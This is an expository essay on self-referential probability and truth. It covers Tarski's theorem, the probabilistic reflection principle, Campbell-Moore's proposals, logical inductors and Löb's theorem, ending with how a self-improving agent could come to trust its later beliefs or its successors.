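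Under the grain of truth condition, such agents converge to what *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is approximately the best given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the agents are. This need not be a Nash equilibrium, and the beliefs about similarity need not be correct. Two agents who always cooperate because they think they are alike never see what would happen if one defected, so they can predict each other's moves perfectly and still be wrong about why the other cooperates.

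## Truth and belief about one's own beliefs: probability in place of a truth predicate

An agent that predicts itself has beliefs about its own beliefs. To reason about them, it needs a language that can describe them, and any such language allows another diagonal argument, which logicians first found by studying truth.

### Tarski's theorem

In the 1930s, Alfred Tarski proved that no language rich enough for arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences, if it obeys classical logic. Such a language can describe its own sentences, because one can give each of them a code number. A predicate True, applied to these numbers, would have to satisfy

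True(φ) if and only if φ

for every sentence φ. For example, "2 + 2 = 4" is true if and only if 2 + 2 = 4.

*Infinitesimally False*, an essay on theories of truth, derives the theorem from this requirement and the diagonal lemma. According to the lemma, for every property that the language can express, there is a sentence provably equivalent to the claim that its own code number has that property. A language that can express truth can also express untruth, so it contains a liar sentence L for which

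L if and only if not True(L).

But the requirement also gives True(L) if and only if L. L would then be true if and only if it were not true, so no predicate can meet the requirement. Banning self-reference would not easily avoid the problem, because the lemma follows from ordinary arithmetic.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* explains Tarski's conclusion that one must define truth for a language in an essentially stronger language. Defining truth for that language takes a still stronger one, and so on. The result is a hierarchy like the hierarchy of oracles, in which no language can define its own truth. Another response is to let some sentences, such as L, be neither true nor false.

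Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found this second response unsatisfying. In an excerpt from their 2013 paper, reproduced in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, they object that the language then has no predicate for testing whether a sentence is undefined. Many properties of interest also become undefined, not just the paradoxical ones. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit where the work began at a workshop.)

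### A principle with strict inequalities

Christiano and his colleagues gave up certainty instead. Their agent gives each sentence φ a probability P(φ), and its language contains a symbol, written here as Prob, for talking about these probabilities. The agent therefore also gives a probability to the sentence "Prob(φ) is less than 0.3".

The probabilities must be coherent. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains coherence in terms of models, which are possible worlds where the agent's axioms hold. We give these worlds weights that add up to 1, and P(φ) is the total weight of the worlds in which φ is true. Provable sentences then get probability 1, and contradictions get 0. But coherence alone doesn't connect Prob with P, so a coherent agent could give φ probability 1 and still be certain that Prob(φ) is not 1.

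The obvious remedy, exact self-knowledge, is impossible for a coherent agent. It would require that P(φ) lies strictly between a and b if and only if the agent is certain that it does. Let H be a sentence equivalent to "Prob(H) < 1". If P(H) is less than 1, the agent is certain of this, and so certain of H, which makes P(H) equal to 1. If P(H) is 1, the agent is certain that Prob(H) is less than 1, so P(H) must be less than 1.

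Christiano and his colleagues therefore keep only one direction. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Prob(φ) < b) = 1.

This is their reflection principle. Yudkowsky's announcement of the result, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, illustrates the principle with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." This sentence, G, is true if and only if Prob(G) < 0.3.

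Suppose P(G) is 0.2. This is strictly between 0.1 and 0.3, so the agent is certain that Prob(G) is too. It is then certain of G, so P(G) must be 1, which contradicts the assumption. Now suppose P(G) is 0.4. The agent is then certain that Prob(G) is above 0.3, and therefore that G is false, so P(G) must be 0, which is again a contradiction. The same argument rules out every value except 0.3.

When P(G) is 0.3, the agent is certain that Prob(G) is between 0.29 and 0.31, between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and so on for every interval with 0.3 strictly inside it. But the principle doesn't apply to an interval that ends at 0.3, so the agent can remain unsure whether Prob(G) is below 0.3. It gives probability 0.3 to "slightly below 0.3" and 0.7 to "0.3 or slightly above". G is equivalent to "slightly below 0.3", so P(G) is 0.3, as required. If the principle allowed equality, the agent would have to be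 certain that Prob(G) is at least 0.3, because P(G) is at least 0.3. It would then be certain that G is false, and the contradiction would return.

A reflective oracle can answer a tied query at random, but P(G) is a fixed number, and G is the definite claim that this number is less than 0.3. An outsider who knows that P(G) is 0.3 can therefore see that G is false. The agent has only reached a consistent state of belief.

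This is much less than a truth predicate would provide. The sentence H, which is equivalent to "Prob(H) < 1", is an even clearer case than G. The reflection principle forces P(H) to be 1, so H is false and the agent is certain of it. The agent makes such mistakes because it cannot know its own probabilities exactly, although it knows them to within any positive margin of error.

### Why such an assignment exists

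The argument so far covers one sentence at a time. Christiano and his colleagues use the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem to show that a single assignment can satisfy the principle for all sentences at once.

A coherent assignment P₂ is a permitted revision of a coherent assignment P₁ if P₂ gives probability 1 to the sentence a < Prob(φ) < b whenever a < P₁(φ) < b is true. An assignment that is a permitted revision of itself satisfies the reflection principle.

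There is always at least one permitted revision. If the axioms don't mention Prob, we can take a world where they hold, interpret Prob as P₁ there, and assign that world probability 1. The set of permitted revisions is also convex, because any weighted average of two coherent assignments that are certain of the list is itself coherent and certain of the list.

Kakutani's theorem also requires the graph to contain its limit points, and the proof needs strict inequalities to show that it does. Suppose a sequence of assignments approaches P₁, and P₁(φ) is strictly between a and b. Eventually the assignments in the sequence also give φ a value between a and b, so their permitted revisions assign probability 1 to a < Prob(φ) < b. Any limit of those revisions therefore does too. If the list included statements with "at most" instead of "less than", the sequence could approach an endpoint from outside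 the range, and this step would fail.

The probability that the permitted revisions give G jumps from 1 to 0 as P₁(G) passes 0.3, like the distancing rule in the epidemic example. At exactly 0.3, they can give G any probability from 0 to 1. The agent doesn't need to toss a coin at 0.3, because being unsure about G is enough.

Like the existence proof for reflective oracles, this proof gives no way to compute such an assignment, and no program can compute one even roughly. Rounding the output of such a program would give "yes" for every provable sentence of arithmetic and "no" for every refutable one, and logicians have proved that no program can do this. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, describes logical inductors, which are computable, but whose estimates of their own probabilities are accurate only to within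 a margin that shrinks over time.

### Is one direction enough?

In the comments on Yudkowsky's announcement, a reader objected that a one-directional principle might not constrain anything. Some theories of truth also keep only one half of Tarski's requirement, and they may count both a sentence and its negation as true. Similarly, an agent could perhaps satisfy the reflection principle trivially, by being certain of every statement of the form a < Prob(φ) < b.

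Christiano replied that coherence rules this out. Prob(φ) stands for a single number, so a coherent agent can't be certain both that it is below 0.4 and that it is above 0.6. A version of the missing direction also follows from the principle. If P(φ) is less than a, the agent is certain that Prob(φ) is less than a. Likewise, if P(φ) is greater than b, the agent is certain that Prob(φ) is greater than b. So if the agent gives positive probability to "Prob(φ) is at least a and at most b", then P(φ) is in that range.

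The two directions differ only at the endpoints. The agent can be certain and correct that a probability is within 0.00001 of 70 percent, but not in general that it is exactly 70 percent. Christiano considered this a minor limitation, since programmers don't rely on exact comparisons between decimal numbers either. This answers the objection well, but the small errors have larger consequences elsewhere.

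One of them concerns infinitely many cases. The agent gives probability 0.3 to Prob(G) being below 0.3. If it is below, the shortfall exceeds 1/n for some whole number n, so the agent also gives probability 0.3 to there being such an n. But for every particular n, the agent is certain that the shortfall does not exceed 1/n. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) describes a more extreme case, where the agent is certain that some number has a property but, for any finite list of numbers, gives probability 0 to the list containing one that does.

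Another reader found a problem with decisions. Let K be equivalent to "Prob(K) < 0.1", so that P(K) is 0.1. Action A yields 10 if K is false and nothing if K is true, so it is worth 9 on average. Action B always yields 5. Suppose the agent is certain that it will take B, and evaluates A using the probability of K given A, which is Prob(K and A) divided by Prob(A). Both of these numbers are infinitesimal, and the reflection principle fixes each only up to an infinitesimal error, so it leaves their ratio open. If the ratio is above one half, the agent values A at less than 5 and takes B, as it expected.

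### Believing in one's own reflection

The reflection principle describes the agent from outside, and the agent need not believe it. We might naturally want the agent to give nonzero probability to the statement R: Prob is coherent, and whenever a < Prob(φ) < b, Prob assigns probability 1 to "a < Prob(φ) < b". The second half of R is called the inner reflection principle, and the principle from the 2013 paper is called the outer reflection principle.

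The 2013 paper noted that an agent certain of its own reflective consistency (R) falls into contradiction. A later proof shows that an agent satisfying the outer principle also falls into contradiction if it gives R any positive probability, such as 0.2. The proof can use H, the sentence equivalent to "Prob(H) < 1".

1. Consider any world in which R is true. If Prob(H) were less than 1 there, Prob would give probability 1 to "Prob(H) < 1", by inner reflection. That statement is equivalent to H, so by coherence Prob(H) would be 1, which is a contradiction. So Prob(H) equals 1 in this world, and H is false.
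2. The worlds in which R is true have a total weight of 0.2. The agent therefore gives "Prob(H) = 1" a probability of at least 0.2, and H a probability of at most 0.8.
3. Since P(H) is less than 1, the outer principle makes the agent certain that Prob(H) is less than 1. This leaves probability 0 for "Prob(H) = 1", which contradicts step 2.

The same steps work for any positive number in place of 0.2. An agent can satisfy the outer principle and be certain of its own coherence. A different agent can be certain of both its own coherence and the inner principle, but only by violating the outer principle. The argument also rules out giving R a small probability at first and then strengthening the agent by conditioning on R.

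The result is a setback for the work's original purpose. Yudkowsky announced the work as a step towards AI systems that can trust successors which reason as they do, which Löb's theorem makes difficult for proof-based systems. He acknowledged at the time that the new principle had not yet removed that obstacle. The 2013 paper left open whether some weaker principle could be both true of an agent and believed by it, while still being useful.

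### Ranges, sets and endless revision

Philosophers arrived at the same problem through rational belief. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) adapts an example about Alice, whose insecure boss will promote her if and only if her degree of belief that she will be promoted is below one half. If Alice knows this and knows her own degrees of belief exactly, no degree of belief is stable. If it is one half or above, she is certain that she won't be promoted, and if it is below one half, she is certain that she will.

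Andy Egan and Adam Elga argue that Alice should refuse to believe that she is in such a situation. That may be reasonable for Alice, but it doesn't help with G, because arithmetic alone proves that G is equivalent to a claim about its own probability. Banning self-referential sentences would not work well either, because whether a sentence refers to itself can depend on outside facts. If a candidate named Smith says he has little confidence in anything the next prime minister says today, his remark refers to itself only if he wins the election.

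The philosopher Michael Caie argues, more radically, that Alice should judge a belief only by how accurate it would be if she held it, and that rational agents may then have to violate the axioms of probability. Campbell-Moore shows that this standard can also require negative degrees of belief, and different degrees of belief in logically equivalent sentences. She rejects the standard, which seems right, because a standard with these consequences is less plausible than the axioms it is supposed to replace.

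Her own 2015 proposal extends Saul Kripke's theory of truth. It starts with sentences that mention neither truth nor probability, uses their values to settle sentences about them, and repeats this until nothing changes. Ordinary claims about probabilities get definite values this way. G depends only on itself, so the process never settles it and gives its probability only as the range from 0 to 1.

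This theory lets Campbell-Moore keep a form of exact self-knowledge by adding the word "true". If it is true that φ has a probability of at least 0.3, the agent is certain that it does. Neither this claim nor its negation ever counts as true for G, so no contradiction follows. The theory can also handle infinitely many cases better than the 2013 assignment. But it gives up some ordinary laws of probability, since "L or not L" does not get probability 1 when L is the liar sentence. A range of 0 to 1 also gives no guidance to an agent who has to bet on G.

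A second version in her thesis uses imprecise probabilities, which represent an agent's beliefs by a set of probability functions instead of one. Suppose Alice's set contains one function that gives the promotion probability 0 and another that gives it probability 1. The first function implies that she lacks confidence and will be promoted, so we should replace its 0 with 1. The second implies that she is too confident, so we should replace its 1 with 0. Both functions change, but the set stays the same, so the set is a fixed point even though neither function is. Each function obeys the usual laws of probability, so the only drawback is that Alice no longer has a single degree of belief.

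Campbell-Moore also develops a revision theory, which keeps classical logic and ordinary probabilities but never settles on a final interpretation. The liar sentence alternates between true and false from one stage to the next, so its probability can be defined as the share of stages at which it is true, which is one half. But the stages continue beyond every finite number, and there is no good reason to call any one of them correct.

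### Axioms without self-knowledge

Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, ask which basic laws can hold if probability applies to sentences that mention probability. ("Typefree" means without a hierarchy of separate probability symbols.) They keep classical logic, single-number probabilities and the usual rules for "or" and "not". They also keep necessitation, the rule that once we have proved a sentence from the axioms, we may conclude that its probability is 1.

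This leaves little room for self-knowledge. Suppose we add the axiom that if Prob(φ) = 1, then the agent is certain that Prob(φ) = 1. If Prob(H) were 1, the agent would be certain of that, and therefore certain that H is false, which is incompatible with Prob(H) = 1. So Prob(H) is less than 1. But this is equivalent to H, so we have proved H, and by necessitation Prob(H) is 1, which is a contradiction.

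They also have to reject a principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen considered uncontroversial. Under this principle, φ has probability a given that your probability for φ is a. For H and a = 1, this means that H must be certain given that Prob(H) = 1, but H is false if Prob(H) = 1. The principle can therefore hold only if "Prob(H) = 1" has probability 0. But then H has probability 1, and since we have proved this, necessitation makes "Prob(H) = 1" certain, which contradicts its having probability 0.

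With these restrictions, the system proves no new theorems of ordinary mathematics, and all its theorems can be true of the ordinary whole numbers. This changes if we add countable additivity, the usual rule for infinitely many cases. Under this rule, the probability that some number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that one of the first n numbers has it. The stronger system is still consistent, but it proves that some number has a certain property while also proving, for each particular number, that it lacks the property. Cieśliński and colleagues consider this almost as bad as a contradiction and recommend doing without the rule.

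Degrees of truth have a similar problem. In the logic that *Infinitesimally False* considers, sentences can have any truth value from 0 to 1, and L gets one half. Brouwer's theorem guarantees consistent values for any finite collection of self-referential sentences, because the logic allows only continuous operations. But infinitely many continuous operations can combine into a discontinuous one. Greg Restall used this in 1994 to construct a sentence whose value would have to be 0 if it were 1, and 1 if it were anything less. The essay proposes a value infinitesimally below 1 for this sentence, but concedes that this may only create a new hierarchy of theories, each able to define truth for smaller ones but not for itself.

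## Logical induction and trust in one's later self

The 2013 reflection principle describes an agent with consistent beliefs about its own beliefs, but no program can compute such an agent. The difficulty arises even when the agent isn't reasoning about itself. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Arithmetic then proves this, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. By the laws of probability, a statement is at least as probable as any statement that implies it. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything. The statistician I. J. Good discussed this problem in 1950.

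A perfect Bayesian gives probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable sentence, and we have seen that no program can do this even roughly. The usual defence of the probability laws requires the same omniscience. Bruno de Finetti and others argued that someone who violates the laws will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who has calculated a digit of π can also offer bets that are certain to lose to anyone who is still unsure of it, and they will accept.

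*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) keeps the betting argument but restricts the bookmakers. The reasoner may lose some money to people who know more, but it only has to avoid unlimited losses to any betting strategy that a program can produce efficiently. A program can meet this weaker requirement.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

A program called the deductive process publishes more and more theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for each sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.70 means the reasoner assigns the sentence a probability of 70 percent. The reasoner must accept any trade at its listed prices.

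A trader is a program that each day produces a trading strategy that determines how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices. An efficient trader takes no longer than some fixed power of n to produce its strategy on day n.

The theorems published so far rule out some ways of labelling sentences true or false, using only the logic of "and", "or" and "not". We value a trader's holdings under each labelling that remains. A trader exploits the market if its possible net worth over time has a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

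Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 and gains 50 cents every day after that, forever, so the market is not a logical inductor.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. For example, it might buy ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten shares of B at 30 cents, for a total of $5. If the deductive process then publishes "A or B", the shares are together worth at least $10, even if arithmetic settles neither A nor B. Another trader might compare the price of each sentence with the price of its double negation, then buy the cheaper one and sell the other, without interpreting either sentence.

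Ruling out each kind of profit forces the prices to follow some pattern. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain 20 cents each time, so every price must eventually settle down. By similar arguments, the limiting prices obey the laws of probability.

The prices can also become accurate before proofs are available. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. For any particular input n, one can prove it by running the program, which might take 2^n days. But the sentence stating it for input n is easy to write down, so a trader can buy that sentence on day n if its price is low and wait for the proof. The sentence's price on day n must therefore approach 1 as n grows, or the trader could make unlimited profits. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy,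 who learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

### How the algorithm sets the prices

The algorithm simulates all efficient traders, adding one more each day. For every trader k and every whole number b, it first makes a copy of the trader with a budget of b dollars, which is the most the copy can lose. If an order could take the copy's losses beyond b, the algorithm scales the order down. Once the copy may have lost all b dollars, the copy stops trading.

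The algorithm then multiplies each copy's order by 2^(−k−b) and adds up the results. We can think of the total as the order of a single trading firm. Even if every copy lost its whole budget, the firm would lose only $2, because the sum of b · 2^(−k−b) over all k and b is 2.

The next step is to find prices at which the firm cannot make a significant profit. The firm's order depends on the prices, so the solution is a fixed point of a map from prices to prices. The map adds to each sentence's price the number of shares the firm would buy (or subtracts the number it would sell), then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. If the traders respond continuously to prices, this map is continuous, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point.

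At a fixed point, the firm buys a sentence only if its price is 1 and sells it only if its price is 0. A share is worth at most $1, so the firm cannot profit by paying $1 for it or by giving it away, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

For example, suppose two traders trade one sentence at price x. The first has weight 1/2 and wants to buy 0.4 − x shares, which means selling if x is above 0.4. The second has weight 1/4 and wants to buy 0.8 − x shares. The firm's order is 0.4 − 0.75x, which is zero at a price of about 0.53. At that price, the second trader buys exactly what the first sells. One of them will turn out to be wrong, and a trader that keeps losing eventually runs out of money and stops affecting prices.

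Calculating the fixed point exactly may be impossible, so the algorithm searches through all lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. The firm therefore gains less than $1 in total.

The limit on the firm's gain also limits every individual trader's gain. The third trader's copy with a budget of $5 has weight 2^(−8), or 1/256. If it gained G dollars, the firm would gain at least G/256 − 2, since the other copies lose the firm at most $2 in total. The firm gains less than $1, so G is below $768. A trader that exploited the market would gain without limit on some finite budget, so no efficient trader exploits it.

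### Why traders may not use sharp thresholds

Brouwer's theorem applies only because the traders respond continuously to prices. Without this rule, there would be no logical inductors, because a trader could exploit every possible market. Let χ be a sentence that is true exactly if its own price today is below 0.5, and suppose a trader buys one share of χ at any price below 0.5 and sells one at any other price. At a price of 0.49, the trader pays 49 cents for a share worth $1, and at 0.5 it receives 50 cents for a share worth nothing. With a new sentence of this kind for each day, it could do this forever, waiting for one bet to settle before making the next.

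The map behind the algorithm would also have no fixed point, because it would send every price below 0.5 to 1 and every other price to 0. A similar jump occurs when authorities impose distancing at a sharp threshold.

A continuous trader can only approximate this strategy. It might buy one share at 0.49 or less, sell one at 0.51 or more, and change its order gradually in between. At exactly 0.5 it does not trade, and at 0.4999 it buys a hundredth of a share and gains half a cent. The market can therefore make the trader's profit arbitrarily small by setting the price close enough to 0.5.

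Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on how precisely traders can see the prices. Noise could impose the same limit. They mention a possible variant in which traders see only random samples instead of prices, so that a sentence with a price of 0.3 appears as "true" with probability 0.3. A trader that looks at ten samples cannot reliably tell 0.499 from 0.501, and its average order is a polynomial in the price, so it has no jumps. The standard version does not need randomization because its continuity rule has the same effect, much as it does in Foster and Hart's calibration test.

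### A sentence about its own price

For a threshold p between 0 and 1, let χₙ be a sentence that is true exactly when its price on day n is below p. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n converges to p as n grows.

Suppose instead that the price were below p − ε on infinitely many days, for some fixed ε > 0. A trader could buy χₙ only when its price is below p, increasing its order gradually from zero as the price falls. Every sentence it buys is true, so it gains more than 1 − p per share. It holds at most one unsettled share at a time, because it waits until the deductive process has worked out the price in question before buying again. It therefore risks at most $1 and gains without limit, which is impossible. If the price were above p + ε on infinitely many days, a trader could sell χₙ instead, and every share it sold would be worthless.

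Now let p be 0.8. After enough days, the price of χₙ is always extremely close to 0.8. Sometimes it is slightly below, which makes χₙ true, and sometimes it is at or slightly above, which makes χₙ false. If an efficient trader could predict which days the price would be below 0.8, it could buy on those days and sell on the others. The inductor's prices must therefore have no pattern that such a trader can use.

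The proportion of true sentences keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80 percent, so if it converges, it converges to that value. It does converge if we count only days far enough apart for a trader to work out whether each sentence is true before the next one comes up. The truth of these sentences then looks to an efficient trader like tosses of a coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time.

The inductor is still a deterministic program, so anyone with enough computing power can run it, look up the price on day n and see whether χₙ is true. The inductor eventually does this too, and on later days its price for χₙ goes to 0 or 1. Distant digits of π are random in the same sense. As long as no efficient method predicts them, the inductor gives each one a 10 percent chance of being a 7 until it can calculate the digit.

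A logical inductor does better than the agent of the 2013 reflection principle in one respect, because the probability it assigns to such sentences matches how often they are true.

The margin of error in a logical inductor's estimates of its own probabilities shrinks towards zero, provided that a program can efficiently generate the sequence of sentences. This is a computable, gradually improving version of the reflection principle.

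### Löb's theorem and the successor problem

An agent that designs a more capable program, or just continues to think tomorrow, has to decide whether to rely on reasoning it hasn't done yet. If the agent accepts only proofs, Löb's theorem, which helped proof-based programs cooperate, makes this reliance hard to justify, because a system that proves "if S is provable, then S is true" also proves S.

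The proof uses three facts about ordinary systems for arithmetic. First, if the system proves a statement A, it also proves that A is provable. Second, it proves that if "A implies B" and A are both provable, then B is provable. Third, it proves that if A is provable, then "A is provable" is provable.

Suppose the system proves "if S is provable, then S". The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". The system can now reason as follows:

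1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then S" is provable, because it is equivalent to L.
2. Since L is provable, "L is provable" is provable too. Combining this with step 1, S is provable.
3. By assumption, if S is provable, then S is true. So if L is provable, then S.
4. That conclusion is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L.
5. The system can therefore prove that L is provable, and by step 3 it has proved S.

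If S is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, the assumption amounts to a proof that the system is consistent. Löb's theorem therefore implies that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Suppose an agent acts only after proving that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. To approve the successor, the agent wants to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. It knows that the successor will take an action only if the axioms prove the action safe. So for each possible action, it needs to prove "if the axioms prove this action safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only if it can already prove the action safe.

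This defeats the purpose of building a successor, which is to let it find good actions that the agent has not examined. The agent would have to check every action the successor could take, including dangerous ones that the successor would never choose and that cannot be proved safe.

The agent can approve a successor with weaker axioms. Suppose we start with ordinary arithmetic and repeatedly add an axiom stating that everything the previous system proves is true. An agent with ten such axioms can trust a successor with nine, which can trust one with eight, and so on. But after ten generations, none of the added axioms are left. An agent that wants to keep improving itself would have to accept weaker and weaker reasoning or trust its successors without a proof.

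### A probabilistic Löb theorem

We might expect the same obstacle for an agent that uses probabilities. The corresponding theorem would apply to any probability threshold above 0. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, the theorem would be that a system proves Q whenever it proves "if Q has probability at least 0.9, then Q".

qmaurmann (2014), in *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, describes an attempt to prove such a theorem, which was meant to settle sentences like "This sentence is probably true". In ordinary logic, Löb's theorem shows that "This sentence is provable" is indeed provable, because the required assumption holds trivially. The 2013 reflection principle by itself doesn't settle the probabilistic version. If a sentence is equivalent to the claim that its own probability is above one half, the principle allows its probability to be either 0 or 1.

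Adapting Löb's proof to probabilities shows where the difficulty lies. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "if L has probability at least 0.95, then Q". The original proof uses the fact that if a sentence is provable, then it is provable that the sentence is provable. The corresponding rule for probabilities needs a small margin of error. For example, if L has probability at least 0.951, then the system is almost certain that L has probability at least 0.95.

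With this rule, the steps lead to "if L has probability at least 0.951, then Q". This is slightly weaker than L, which is the same statement with 0.95 in place of 0.951, so the system has not proved L and the argument stops. The gap can be as small as one likes, but the proof works only if it is zero.

No other proof of the probabilistic Löb theorem would work either, because there is a simple counterexample. Let Q be 0 = 1. The system proves that Q is false, so it can prove that the negation of Q has probability above 0.9. If it can also prove that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that 0 = 1 has probability below 0.1. It can therefore prove "if 0 = 1 has probability at least 0.9, then 0 = 1", because it can prove that the condition is false. If the theorem held, the system would then have to prove 0 = 1.

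The counterexample relies only on the two facts just mentioned, not on how accurately the system estimates its own probabilities in general. The same argument does not work for an ordinary formal system, because the system would have to prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable, and Gödel's theorem prevents this.

So probability removes the obstacle, but it doesn't yet give the agent a reason to trust its successor. The agent shouldn't want to prove that an action is safe whenever its successor gives it a 95 percent chance of being safe, because about one in twenty such actions will be unsafe even if the successor is well calibrated. A more useful form of trust is for the agent to give an action at least a 95 percent chance of being safe, assuming that its successor will too.

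### Trust in later beliefs

Logical inductors have roughly this property with respect to their own later beliefs. On day n, "later" can mean the next day or day 2^n, by which time the inductor will have done far more computation than it can now simulate.

Garrabrant and colleagues first prove that an inductor does not expect its beliefs to change in a particular direction. Its present probability for a sentence approaches the average probability it expects to assign later. If it gave a sentence probability 0.3 today but expected to assign it 0.6 on average next year, a trader could buy the sentence now and sell it next year.

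Their self-trust theorem adds a condition. Let φ be a sentence and p a threshold, and let w be a weight that depends on the later probability of φ. The weight is 0 if that probability is p or less, 1 if it is p + δ or more, and rises in a straight line in between. Writing E for the inductor's present expectation, and counting φ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, the theorem is

E(φ · w) ≥ p · E(w),

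up to an error that approaches zero as the days pass. The sentences and the values of δ must follow patterns that a program can generate efficiently.

Let p be 0.95 and δ be 0.01. Suppose the inductor assigns a 20 percent chance to its later probability for φ being above 0.96, and an 80 percent chance to it being below 0.95. Then E(w) is 0.2, so the inductor must assign at least 0.19 to φ being true and its later probability being high. Its current probability for φ, conditional on the later probability being high, is therefore at least 0.19/0.2, or 95 percent, even if its current unconditional probability for φ is only 30 percent.

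The weight has to rise gradually because of sentences like χₙ. If φ is true exactly when its later probability is below 0.5, then φ is false whenever that probability is 0.5 or more. An inductor that supposes the later probability is at least 0.5 therefore correctly gives φ a probability near 0. With a sharp threshold at 0.5, the theorem would be false, because it would require this probability to be at least 0.5.

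The gradual weight removes the conflict. The later probability will exceed 0.5 by at most a tiny fraction of δ, so w is close to zero and the inequality requires almost nothing. The inductor assigns φ a very low probability conditional on its later probability being exactly 0.5, but a probability of about 0.5 conditional only on the later probability being extremely close to 0.5. It can therefore trust its later beliefs in general while judging paradoxical sentences more accurately than its later self.

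Löb's theorem does not prevent a logical inductor from trusting its later beliefs, because the inductor never proves that they are accurate. It learns to trust them because traders would profit if its prices failed to reflect how well its later beliefs have done. It learns to trust its axioms in a similar way. For any computable function f, it becomes nearly certain by day n that no proof with at most f(n) symbols derives a contradiction from them. But its probability that no proof of any length derives a contradiction never reaches 1.

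The theorem doesn't guarantee this trust when later confidence is very unlikely. Its error applies to the whole inequality, before we divide by E(w). If the chance of later confidence shrinks towards zero, so do both sides, and the theorem allows any conditional probability. For example, if the chance of a sudden, confident warning from the inductor's later self falls to one in n by day n, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the inductor would take such a warning seriously.

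### From beliefs to actions

Self-trust solves only part of the successor problem. The theorem covers one inductor at two times, with the same deductive process, but an agent may want to build a successor with a different design. Even if the successor uses the same inductor, trusting its beliefs does not mean trusting how it will act on them. The theorem applies equally to two successors with identical, accurate probabilities, even if one chooses the action most likely to be safe and the other chooses the action least likely to be safe.

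To choose between building them and building nothing, the agent also has to estimate what would happen in each case. Garrabrant and colleagues leave this problem open. Once the deductive process shows that a deterministic agent will not take some action, the action's probability goes to 0, and probabilities conditional on it may become unreasonable. Similarly, mathematicians before 1994 could sensibly discuss what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, but now that it has been proved, anything follows from its falsehood.

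A logical inductor also cannot focus on the questions that matter for a decision. It assigns probabilities to more and more sentences, whether or not anyone needs them. An agent that must soon decide whether a successor is safe would want to spend its time on that question.

The most serious gap is that the logical induction criterion alone cannot guarantee a sensible belief on any particular day. One theorem shows that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we change all its prices on any finite number of days. An inductor could therefore give "1 + 1 = 2" a probability of 0 for the first trillion days. The criterion may be enough for an agent that makes many small decisions and can recover from early mistakes, but it is little help to an agent that has to decide once whether to hand control to a successor.

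### No deadline for the right answer

A better algorithm could avoid the absurd early prices, but no algorithm can calculate in general how long to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price will stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence is provable. We could then find out whether any given sentence is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and the other for a margin and a day after the calculated deadline on which the price is still too low.

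If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If it isn't provable, its limiting price is below 1, as Garrabrant and colleagues note, so the second search eventually succeeds. Together, the searches would decide whether any given sentence of arithmetic is provable, which no program can do. So each day's prices are computable, but there is no computable bound on how long they take to become accurate.

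The algorithm is also far too slow to use. For each candidate list of prices, it checks the firm's possible profit under every way of assigning true or false to the sentences in the order. An order with 100 sentences has 2^100 such assignments, or about 10^30, and the algorithm may have to try an enormous number of lists. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge its "abysmal runtime" and compare it to Solomonoff induction, which is also useless in practice but shares its basic idea with many practical methods. They think a small market of simple traders could plausibly learn useful logical patterns in a limited field, but had not tested this.

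The limiting beliefs are limit-computable but, like those of a perfect Bayesian, not computable. A logical inductor also does not become certain of a general claim about the whole numbers that its axioms fail to prove, even if every case of the claim is confirmed. Many people would want an ideal reasoner to generalize in this way. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that no beliefs a program can approximate will always do so while also satisfying even a weak form of the probability laws and avoiding certainty about sentences that the axioms do not settle.

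### Conditioning on infinitely many assumptions

A Bayesian learns by conditioning, replacing the probability of A with the probability of A given the new evidence. Logical inductors can do this too, but the results may look strange early on. If an inductor gives "A and B" a probability of 0.12 and B a probability of 0.01, the usual formula gives A a probability of 1,200 percent given B, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap the answer at 100 percent. In the long run, conditioning works well. For example, if we start with an inductor that knows only basic logic and condition it on the axioms of arithmetic, adding more of them each day, the result is a logical inductor for arithmetic.

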